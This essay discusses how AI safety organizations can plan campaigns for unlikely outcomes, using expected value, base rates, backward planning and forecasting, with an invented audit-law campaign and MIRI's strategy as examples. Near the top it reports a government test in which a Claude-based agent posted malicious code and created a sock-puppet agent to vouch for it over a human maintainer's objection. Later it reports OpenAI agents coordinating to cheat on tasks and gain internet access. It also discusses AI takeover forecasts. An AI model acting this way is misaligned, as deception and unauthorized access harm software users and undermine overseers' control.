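# How AI safety organizations should plan when success requires engineering improbable outcomes

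## The planning problem

AI safety organizations try to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, above all from systems that people can no longer control. Some research ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Advocacy groups press governments and companies for rules. Funders, mostly foundations and rich donors, pay for much of this and so have a large say in who works on what. Many organizations combine these jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest, began with technical research and now argues mainly for government action.

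*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent running on Anthropic's AI model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code.

Most work in the field has a modest aim, such as a paper or a comment on a draft rule. Some organizations want much more, such as a binding national law, an international agreement that its parties can verify, or a change in how the leading laboratories work. These are long shots, meaning outcomes that are unlikely by default and that someone is trying to bring about.

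*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, gives one of the starkest reasons for a small organization to aim for an improbable outcome. It predicts human extinction if researchers use anything like today's methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. For anyone who accepts both claims, nearly all the likely futures are bad, so an organization that aims only at likely outcomes should expect to fail.

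A less pessimistic person can reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10% and, on another occasion, the existential risk at more than 50%; Bensinger and colleagues quote both remarks. Even at the lower figure, the loss is so large that a small cut in its probability could be worth more than certain success at something minor. But even if something improbable has to happen, it doesn't follow from either argument that a particular bill or treaty is the improbable thing on which ten people should spend the next three years.

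There is also little time to find out. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A week later Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, pressed him for a number. Christiano answered that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. The pace of progress had changed his view. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member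 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month. Hinton, at the same lectures, conceded that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view that the laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms now. Although his numbers are one man's judgment, a planner who gives them even some weight has to allow for the possibility that, in the first year of a three-year campaign for a law, the systems it was supposed to regulate will overtake the campaign.

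### Forecasts, base rates and expected value

A forecast is the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date, such as Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases. For example, the economist Frank Knight observes in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that a nearly constant share of champagne bottles bursts during production. The producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but he knows the share, so he treats the loss as a fixed cost and includes it in the price.

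A base rate's reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. A badly chosen class can make the base rate misleading even if the cases are counted accurately. Knight repeats a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This is not evidence that the Philippines were a healthy place, because the general population, unlike the army, includes infants and the very old.

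Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If the results have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, then

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …

A ticket that pays $60 if a fair die shows a six, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $60 × 1/6, or $10.

None of these terms accounts for the planner's own effect on events. Knight thought that all deliberate action rests on inferring both what the future would have been without our interference and how our action will change it. For an organization, the first is the default probability, the chance of the outcome if the organization does nothing. The added probability is the chance if the organization acts, minus the default. Suppose a law has a 3% chance of passing without a campaign and a 5% chance with one. The added probability is two percentage points,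 which is all the campaign's money has bought. If the law passes, its supporters will be tempted to take full credit, even though it might have passed without the campaign.

This subtraction is sensitive to error when the numbers are small. Knight lists several sources of error: we see the present incompletely, misjudge where it is heading and what our actions will do, and then don't carry out those actions quite as we imagined. An error of two percentage points in a forecast of 60% hardly matters to most decisions, but in this example it is as large as the campaign's entire effect.

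### Risk and uncertainty

The champagne producer can rely on his number because he has thousands of bottles. Knight is best known for asking what happens when there is nothing comparable to count.

Knight began with a fair die, where anyone can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. Nobody can calculate from first principles whether a house will burn, but an insurer can count fires among many similar houses, and by covering all of them it turns an unpredictable loss into a steady cost. Other situations, such as whether a legislature will pass the first law of its kind, are too nearly unique to group with similar cases, so people can only form an opinion about the chances. Knight reserves the word "risk" for chances that people can measure, by calculation or by counting, and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for situations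 in which there is no reliable basis for assigning probabilities.

Knight thought numbers could still be useful under uncertainty. He wrote that a person facing a single decision expresses his opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and then feels about it as he would about any other probability. For that one decision, it makes no practical difference whether the chance is measurable. Knight also thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular in groups, since errors of judgment partly cancel out. An organization can therefore give its law a 3% chance of passing, but that figure isn't based on a thousand cases, as it was with the bottles. And because the organization is campaigning for only one law, it has no other cases over which to average out its mistakes.

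Knight then listed ways of coping with uncertainty. People can pool many cases, hand the uncertainty to those better able to bear it, spread the losses thinly, or avoid the more uncertain lines of business. He also listed better prediction and greater control of the future, which he thought so obvious that they needed little discussion. When success is improbable, they need a good deal of discussion, because planners disagree about whether to rely on prediction or control.

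The blog post *How to Understand and Mitigate Risk* compares making a decision to drawing a marble from a bag. If the bag is transparent, you can count the marbles and calculate the odds. If it is opaque but its contents stay the same, you can draw a few marbles and estimate the rest. Neither method works if the contents change faster than anyone can sample them, an opponent is tampering with them, or there is a stick of dynamite among the marbles. AI policy in 2026 looks like a bag whose contents are changing while several people reach in to alter them. One remedy in the post is to add helpful marbles of your own before you draw.

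That idea is appealing, but the post offers no evidence that it works. It also applies only when an organization already has enough resources to change the odds, a condition enthusiasts could easily overlook. Whether ten people have enough resources to influence a national legislature is a factual question, and the answer is quite possibly no.

### The Audit Campaign

The Audit Campaign, an invented organization, has ten staff and spends $2 million a year. Within three years it wants a national law requiring independent audits of the most capable AI models, so that people outside the companies developing them also check whether they are safe. The default probability of such a law, meaning the probability if the Audit Campaign does nothing, is 3%. The organization will spend $6 million and thirty person-years trying to get it passed.

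The 3% and the staff are both fictional, and the 3% is not an estimate for any real bill. A real bill does have a similar aim. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page that tracks the bill through the US Congress, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and in early September 2026 it showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would have a federal official license and oversee independent verifiers of AI developers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors.

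The outlook for that bill is mixed. On September 15, 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of it, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Support from a company that the bill would regulate helps its chances. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had come out of committee over the summer, and as of September 17 none had reached the House floor. That record is limited evidence against this bill, because the eleven had had only a few months and may not be the right reference class for a bill with industry support. A forecaster who considered all this might well estimate the bill's chances at above 3%.

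### Two planners

Suppose the board of the Audit Campaign asks two planners for advice. The ranker sorts projects by their probability of success times their value. The builder asks what she can make happen with the resources she has.

The ranker starts with a list of everything the staff could do with their three years. Suppose it has only two candidates, the law and a technical manual for auditors. She scores the manual at 2 on the board's scale of value and thinks the staff's work would add 50 percentage points to the chance that a good one exists, so the expected value of working on it is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The law is worth 100, and she guesses that a campaign would add two percentage points to its chance of passing, so the campaign's expected value is 0.02 × 100 = 2 and the law ranks higher. But if the campaign would add only half a percentage point, its expected value is 0.5 and the manual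 ranks higher. The choice depends on whether the campaign would add more or less than one percentage point, and no record of past cases is detailed enough to settle that.

She is still right to insist on the exercise. Forecast-driven prioritization, which means choosing what to work on mainly by estimated probabilities, would in its crudest form reject the law at once because its probability is only 3%. Multiplying by value at least keeps it under consideration. It also makes the staff write down their odds where other people can challenge them. Knight noted that people readily stake a small sum on a large prize at bad odds, and that they believe in their own luck most stubbornly when the result depends on their own judgment. The founder of a campaign for an improbable law fits this description fairly well, so it helps to have other people check the odds.

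The builder begins with the staff. Suppose one of them used to draft bills for a legislative committee, two have tested AI models professionally, and an insurance company has been asking them how it might judge the safety of AI products. She sees that the insurer and a willing AI developer could jointly fund a trial audit, which she can start working on this month. A successful trial might give legislators something to copy. It might also lead the insurer to require audits from its customers, in which case the Audit Campaign could decide that insurance contracts are a better route than a law. She thinks the 3% describes a world in which she does nothing.

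This is reasonable up to a point, but a capable staff can always make something happen, and three busy years of trial audits and friendly meetings might not make a law any more likely. The builder has no obvious way to notice this, or to tell whether the manual would have been a better use of the money. Other people are also trying to shape the same future, some with far larger budgets and the opposite aim.

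So the planners disagree partly about facts, namely how much of the outcome depends on what this organization does, compared with elections, accidents and its opponents' efforts, and whether anyone can estimate that share before trying. If a decent estimate is available, the builder is ignoring useful information, but otherwise the ranker's calculations make a guess look more precise than it is.

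Planners in this position can use four developed methods. The ranker uses expected-value planning, which means estimating the probability and value of each possible result and choosing the course with the highest probability-weighted total. The builder's approach is close to effectuation, a term Saras Sarasvathy coined from her research on expert entrepreneurs. In effectuation, planners start with their available means and committed partners and let the goal take shape from them. In real options planning, an organization makes a small investment now to gain the option of making a larger one later. When nobody can say which future is likely, planners can use robust planning, which means looking for actions that turn out tolerably well across many different futures. A board can mix these methods up to a point, but an expected-value ranking might favor spending the whole $6 million on the law,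 while a robust plan would reserve some of it for work that is still useful if the law fails.

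## Choosing a target and working out what it requires

The Audit Campaign wants a law requiring independent audits, but its staff don't yet know what passing one would require. One way to find out is to plan backwards from success. The planner imagines the law in force, asks what must have happened just before that, and keeps asking until she reaches something the staff could start on this month. The president must have signed the law. Before that, the legislature must have passed it in a floor vote, after a committee approved it and a legislator agreed to sponsor it. So the staff should begin by looking for a sponsor. The builder would instead begin with the people and partners she already has.

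MIRI has done the same exercise for a much harder target. In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) worked out that a treaty would need an international body to monitor AI development, a ban on large training runs, and limits on research. He acknowledged that verifying compliance would be hard, especially telling benign AI work from dangerous work. Three months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. This planning is useful even before any government is interested, because engineers can work on verification in the meantime.

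BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has published one strategist's notes on planning both forwards and backwards. He first worked forwards from about five risks, which produced some 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of interventions. Most of the interventions were small fixes, and they gave him little sense of what to do first. Working backwards through milestones gave him clearer priorities. The first milestone was learning to control powerful AI, and the next was getting developers to deploy only controlled systems. But the milestones did not form a strict sequence, because somebody might use AI to seize power while others were still negotiating over deployment. The notes cover one person's experience over a hundred-odd hours, and they don't show whether backward plans work better once people carry them out.

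The Audit Campaign's staff can also ask why they want the law. Corin Katzke, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, uses the term "theory of victory" for a description of how the world averts an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent disempowerment. He thinks such theories may be more useful than lists of threats, because it is easier to design a strategy that reaches one outcome than one that avoids many. A good theory of victory should be plausible, guide action, and be sustainable, meaning that the risk keeps falling. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. An audit law that only held the annual risk steady would therefore fail this test, though Katzke allows that it may be best to pursue something more tractable first to buy time. The staff should at least be able to say what happens when a model fails its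 audit. If nobody can then stop the company from using the model, it's hard to see how the law fits into any theory of victory.

### Planning when the odds are poor

Backward planning often produces a list of things that have never happened before, and people find such lists hard to take seriously. In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, Drexler considers it dangerous to dismiss them. If a world can avoid disaster only by solving several unprecedented problems, any scenario in which it solves them all looks unrealistic, so planners neglect the only scenarios that turn out well. Drexler wants planners to start from success and look for its preconditions, as participants do, rather than trace causes forward and debate the odds like spectators. If success requires solving X, Y and Z, someone working on X should assume that people will also solve Y and Z, since solving X won't matter otherwise.

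This is good advice for designing work but not for deciding whether to fund it. A staff member preparing for the floor vote should assume that the committee has approved the bill, because her preparations are useless if it hasn't. The board can't assume this when it decides whether to hire her, because her salary will be wasted if the committee doesn't approve the bill.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is much warier of convenient assumptions. On April 1, 2022, he announced, partly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He thought humanity was very likely doomed, because nobody had a workable plan for alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Doubling a chance of survival that is close to zero leaves it close to zero, which is hard on morale. So he proposed to score projects by how far they raise the log odds of survival,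 and he called the result dignity. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

dignity gained = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds).

Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about one point, as does raising it from 1% to 2%. Someone who sees almost no hope can therefore still tell a better project from a worse one.

Yudkowsky also described how people in a desperate position fool themselves. When they meet an unpleasant possibility, they say that everyone is doomed if it's true and decide that they may as well assume it's false. He thinks a planner can do this about once, but people do it repeatedly. A planner who makes five such assumptions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, has prepared for a situation that has only about a 3% chance of being real.

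Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the strategy but finds the slogan depressing. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind will usually lose if she tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which cards could still win her the game, called her outs, and play as though one of them is coming. Ladish expects that any viable plan for AI will need several things to go right, and thinks it legitimate to work on one of them even when the others look unlikely. He distinguishes this from assuming something because it's comfortable, since the other things have to go right for anyone to survive, no matter who is working on them.

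Readers of his post objected that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well. Someone who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed, and may talk herself into something reckless. For example, the Audit Campaign could try so hard to alarm the public that it scares off the insurance company, whose contracts might have been the better route. Another reader pointed out that a hundred people who each play to their own outs will often work against each other. Playing to your outs doesn't solve this problem, which is serious for a field made up of many small organizations.

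Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, doubted that the odds were so poor in the first place. In 2023 he argued that luck and fairly ordinary measures gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, even if the safety field hardly grew. Most successful human ventures look like a mess from up close, he thought, and a flawed safety standard can still change how companies behave. He also distinguished a plan from a playbook. You need a plan when you will almost certainly fail by default and have to hit several goals to succeed. A playbook is a set of measures that each help somewhat even if the others fail. His own included alignment research, information security, safety standards, and a careful AI company that keeps up with its rivals. (He disclosed that his wife is the president of one such company, Anthropic.)

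The events of summer 2026 were not encouraging for anyone relying on ordinary measures. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how swarms of OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and get access to the internet. Humans did not lose control of the world, though, so Karnofsky can still say that luck has held. Whichever side is right about survival, passing a law requires a plan in Karnofsky's sense, because a bill with a sponsor but no majority changes very little.

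### How MIRI chose a policy target

MIRI chose a strategy it thought unlikely to succeed and published its reasons. By the end of 2020, its leaders thought a research program begun in 2017 had largely failed. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

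Events in 2023 had persuaded Bourgon that the chance had at least gone up. Policymakers and the public had taken extinction risk more seriously than MIRI expected, and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement about it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom. Bourgon's fallback, if governments would not agree to a halt, was for them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to.

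His reasoning is sound for choosing between routes to a single outcome. All of MIRI's plans aim at human survival, so success has the same value under each, and MIRI only needs to rank their chances, not know whether the best plan has a 1% or a 10% chance. But the plan with the best chance may not be the one a particular organization can contribute to most. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, made roughly this point in a dissent printed with the update. She thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage, and she expected more from persuading decision-makers at the laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter questioned the pessimism about research itself. He estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and argued that their failure was therefore only weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

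A few months later, MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* made a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development its objective and said that nothing less would prevent disaster. *Communications in Hard Mode*, an essay by a new member of the communications staff, explains that MIRI isn't asking for a halt as a way to bargain for weaker rules. Holding out for a halt makes sense if weaker rules are worth almost nothing, as MIRI believes. An organization less sure of that has to compare pursuing a halt with pursuing weaker rules.

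MIRI's outlook is still grim, and it repeated its warning of catastrophe in a May 2026 blog post (MIRI, 2026). In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. The politics look better than before. On its updates page, MIRI cites calls for a possible industry slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees.

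Even people who want a halt disagree about which version to push for. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander supports advocacy for a global pause but objects to campaigns that mainly raise awareness and urge developers to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz disagrees with him but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look.

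MIRI's newest project is an advertising campaign for the general public, with plans for a cinema video and outdoor advertisements in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complains that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so viewers may learn only that extinction is bad. Another reader thought this was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Working backwards from its goal would at least give MIRI something to measure, such as whether viewers become more likely to contact a legislator. MIRI's past projects are a poor guide to who is right, because MIRI said during its 2025 fundraiser that it meant to try things unlike anything it had done before.

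### The audit law's four conditions

The Audit Campaign can now put numbers, again invented, on its chain.

| Condition | Chance without the campaign | Chance with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A legislator sponsors the bill | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A committee approves it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The legislature passes it in a floor vote | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| The president signs it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.03 | 0.06 |

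Each number is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have, so 0.4 is the chance that the committee approves a bill that already has a sponsor. Without the campaign, the chance of a law is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, the 3% default probability. Spending $6 million makes a sponsor much more likely and wins over some votes on the floor, which raises the chance of a law by three percentage points, to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.06.

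The ranker's earlier figure of two points was a guess. The new figure also rests on guesses, but people can check each one separately. For example, a former committee aide can dispute the 0.4 without having an opinion about the president.

The table shows that the staff could succeed at the most obvious first job, finding a sponsor, and still expect to fail. Even a guaranteed sponsor would raise the chance of a law only from 3% to 6%, because the three later steps all go well just 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). Improving only the odds of a sponsor adds 1.8 points, and improving only the floor vote adds 0.75. Doing both adds 3 points, more than the sum of the two, because extra floor votes are worth more when a bill is more likely to get that far. A board that cuts the floor vote budget halfway through therefore also reduces the value of the work it has already paid for.

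### Comparing targets by added probability

Suppose the board is also considering a weaker rule that would make AI companies publish the results of their own safety tests. The rule has a 60% chance of passing without the organization's help, and the same $6 million would raise that to 61%. A board that wants a win would much prefer this rule to the law, because the organization would probably succeed and could tell its donors so.

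But the campaign adds only one percentage point to the weaker rule's chances, against three for the law. The board valued the law at 100. If it values the weaker rule at 20, the gains from the two campaigns are

law: (0.06 − 0.03) × 100 = 3

weaker rule: (0.61 − 0.60) × 20 = 0.2.

The law comes out fifteen times better. To match it, the weaker rule would have to be worth 300 to the board, three times as much as the law.

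Multiplying probability by value can still lead to the wrong choice if the board forgets to subtract what it can expect by doing nothing. Without that subtraction, the weaker rule scores 0.61 × 20 = 12.2 and the law scores 0.06 × 100 = 6, so the board would choose the weaker rule, even though it can expect 12 of those 12.2 units without acting.

Yudkowsky's log odds can also mislead here if a planner uses them to compare different outcomes, which he didn't intend. He applied them to survival, a single outcome with a single starting point, where they rank projects in the same order as added probability does. When outcomes have different starting points, the two rankings can differ. Raising the law's chance from 3% to 6% adds about 1.05 points on his scale, while raising a weaker rule's chance from 60% to 70% adds about 0.64, even though the second campaign adds ten percentage points and the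 first adds three.

A low default probability is not in itself a reason to choose a target. Many outcomes are unlikely because ten people can't do much about them. If the $6 million raised the law's chances only from 3% to 3.1%, the gain would be 0.1, and the weaker rule would be the better choice.

### Related conditions and missing ones

Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if each is the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the staff instead asked four experts, one for each step, how likely that step was to succeed across all the ways the next three years might unfold, and got the same four numbers. Multiplying those would treat the steps as independent, and they probably aren't. For example, a serious AI accident would make sponsors, committees, legislators voting on the floor and the president all more willing to act.

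Say there is a 20% chance of such an accident. If it happens, the four chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. If it doesn't, they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.425. Averaged over both cases, they come to exactly 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, as the experts said. But the chance that all four steps go well is now

0.2 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.425) ≈ 0.089,

or almost 9%, about three times what simple multiplication gives. About nine-tenths of that chance comes from the futures with an accident. A campaign in this position should spend much of its time preparing for one, which it would never learn from the four averages.

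Success at one step can also make the next less likely. A bill might get through committee because the companies hadn't noticed it, then face all their lobbyists when it reaches the floor. In that case, multiplying the separate probabilities of each step overestimates the chance of success.

The opposite error is to leave conditions out. The chain in the table stops at the president's signature, but the Audit Campaign wants audits that catch dangerous models. That also requires the courts to uphold the law (say 0.8), an agency to get the money to enforce it (0.5), and auditors to be able to recognize a dangerous model (0.5). These probabilities multiply to 0.2, so the campaign raises the chance of working audits from 0.6% to 1.2%. If the board assigned its value of 100 to working audits, the gain falls from 3 to 0.6. If the board chose 100 after allowing for the chance that the law might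 not work, the gain is still 3, because discounting it again would count the same doubts twice. The weaker rule needs the same scrutiny, because companies could publish uninformative test results.

A critic can make a project look less likely to succeed than it is by splitting it into many steps. If a project has twenty steps and each gets a probability of 0.8, the whole has about a 1% chance. Some of those steps probably deserve 0.99 once the earlier ones have succeeded, but people hesitate to write down a number that high. A single chain of steps also leaves out other ways to reach the goal. For example, legislators sometimes attach a proposal to a larger bill that has to pass, such as a defense budget, and an audit requirement passed that way wouldn't need its own floor vote.

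## Testing whether forecasts can guide the choice

The staff guessed the 3% in their table. Suppose the board wants a better estimate and pays experienced forecasters with a good record to estimate the chance that an audit law passes within three years. They say 5%. The board still can't put that number straight into its calculation, because it needs to know how much its $6 million would change the chance of the law passing.

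A planner can ask four questions to decide how far such a forecast can guide her. Does it assume the organization does nothing? Does its reference class include only cases where nobody made a comparable attempt? Does publishing it change the outcome? Does the outcome depend on people who are waiting for one another to act?

### Does the forecast assume the organization does nothing?

The forecasters probably know that the Audit Campaign exists. Say they think there is a two-in-three chance that it raises its $6 million and goes ahead. If the law has a 3% chance without the campaign and a 6% chance with it, as in the staff's table, then the accurate forecast is

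(1/3 × 0.03) + (2/3 × 0.06) = 0.05.

A board that mistakes this 5% for the default probability will think the campaign adds one percentage point, when it adds three. The error grows with the organization's reputation. If everyone is certain the campaign will go ahead, the forecast is 6%, and the campaign seems to add nothing.

Estimates of AI risk have the same problem, as one reader pointed out in a comment on the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, someone who was sure that people would divert it could put the chance of extinction at about zero, but people would still need to divert it. For asteroids, a forecaster can instead estimate the risk if nobody acts. The reader thought this was hopeless for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as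 part of making a good product, so nobody can say what a world without safety work would look like. That objection is fair for estimates of extinction risk, but it matters much less to the Audit Campaign, since it isn't hard to imagine a world that lacks one ten-person organization and is otherwise the same.

The obvious remedy is to ask for two forecasts, one with the campaign and one without. Prediction markets offer something that looks similar. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, trades are refunded unless a specified condition is met. The board could compare the price of "the law passes, if the campaign gets its funding" with the price of "the law passes, if it doesn't".

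But the difference between these prices may not measure the campaign's effect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a market on whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad. Traders would then be right to expect a bad economy after a Democratic win, even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it.

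The Audit Campaign could fall into this trap too. In the accident example above, there was a 20% chance of a serious AI accident, and the law had about a 40% chance of passing after an accident and a 1% chance otherwise. Suppose the campaign has no effect whatever on these chances, but an accident also frightens donors, who fund the campaign 90% of the time after an accident and 20% of the time otherwise. Then

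chance of a law if donors fund the campaign: (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.01) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.22

chance of a law if they don't: (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.02.

Traders who got both prices exactly right would make a useless campaign look as if it multiplied the law's chances by ten.

If the board asks separately about futures with and without an accident, the illusion disappears, because the law's chances are then the same whether or not the campaign is funded. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people and machines predict, suggested to Alexander that a causal forecast is a combination of many such conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many to ask human experts about but not too many for an AI system. At least one company already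 tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. It now plans to test them on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Even a perfect version would correct only for the variables somebody had thought of. For smaller decisions, the board can choose at random, which is easier. If it can afford advertisements in only ten of twenty districts and picks the ten at random, an accident can't affect which districts get them, and comparing the two groups gives a fair estimate of the advertisements' effect.

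### Did anyone in the reference class try?

Only a few percent of the bills that members introduce in the US Congress become law, but many of those bills are introduced to please a constituency or make a point, and nobody campaigns for them. That figure may therefore be too low a base rate for an audit law that an organization campaigns for.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bills, 950 have no serious campaign behind them, and 19 of those (2%) pass. Of the 50 that have one, 6 (12%) pass. The base rate for the whole set is 2.5%, but it almost entirely reflects bills without a serious campaign, so it would be wrong to apply it to a bill with one. It would be just as wrong to conclude that campaigning adds ten percentage points, because campaigners tend to pick bills that already have a chance, and some of the six would have passed anyway.

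A forecast rarely has one correct reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and each class has its own base rate.

An enthusiastic founder could use these difficulties as an excuse to ignore base rates, which would be a mistake. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made a strong case for using base rates in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They distinguish an inside view, which predicts how a project will go from its details and the plans for it, from an outside view, which ignores those details and looks at how similar projects turned out.

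Their main example came from Kahneman's experience. He was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making, and the members' estimates of how long it would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. One member was an expert on curricula, so Kahneman asked him about other teams at the same stage. The expert realized about 40% of them had never finished, and none of the rest had taken less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he gave his estimate, which was no more pessimistic than anyone else's. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

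Kahneman and Lovallo think the outside view is much more likely to be realistic than the inside view when people apply both with equal skill. A planner taking the inside view imagines one or two ways the project could go, and can't list all the ways it might run into trouble. The outcomes of past cases already reflect such troubles, so a planner taking the outside view doesn't have to foresee them. This matters for people who start risky projects, because they tend to be overconfident.

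The outside view worked so well for the curriculum because every team in the reference class had tried to write one. The Audit Campaign needs a similar class, such as past campaigns by small groups for the first national rule of its kind. If the staff find 40 such campaigns, and two of them got their law within three years, then 5% is a rough estimate of the law's chance *with* a campaign. To estimate the default, which is the law's chance without a campaign, they'd need a second class of equally ambitious bills that had no organized support. They'd also have to look hard for the failures, because failed groups often close down and their websites disappear.

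### Does publishing the forecast change the outcome?

A forecast about a bill, unlike one about the weather, might affect the outcome, because legislators and donors can read it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges him more interest, which makes a default more likely.

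Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that results from using a prediction model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if no other settings would better predict the outcomes it produces. They proved that a company that keeps retraining its model on the latest outcomes will approach a stable model, provided that the outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. But a stable model isn't always the most accurate one the company could have used, and stability doesn't guarantee that the model's effects are good for the borrowers.

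The idea is simpler for a single forecast. If forecasters publish a probability *f*, and the outcome's real chance after publication is *p*(*f*), then the forecast is accurate when

*f* = *p*(*f*).

This equation can have several solutions. Suppose some undecided legislators will work for the audit bill only if forecasters give it at least a 10% chance. The bill has a 15% chance with their help and a 3% chance without it. A published forecast of either 3% or 15% would then be accurate. A forecaster who always gave such bills a 3% chance would build up an excellent record while helping to defeat them, and nobody could detect this from the record.

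The equation can also have no solution. Suppose that AI companies start lobbying only when the published forecast is above 20%, and that the law has a 30% chance of passing without their lobbying and a 10% chance with it. A forecast of 30% then lowers the chance to 10%, while a forecast of 10% raises it to 30%.

A planner can avoid both problems by keeping the forecast private. Publishing inflated odds, as the first example might tempt a campaign to do, would backfire as soon as people stopped believing them. Publishing 50% in that example would also be a lie, because 15% is the only forecast that comes true.

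How much this matters in practice is unclear. The best-known dispute concerns *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and rapidly overtake people. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, criticizes the scenario for making a bad future look inevitable and giving readers little idea of what they could do about it. She recounts that one of its authors told her he didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but also didn't expect the scenario to have that much influence. She thought he was underestimating his influence. Her interviewer contrasted the scenario with bets on the next pope, because the people placing those bets could not affect the result.

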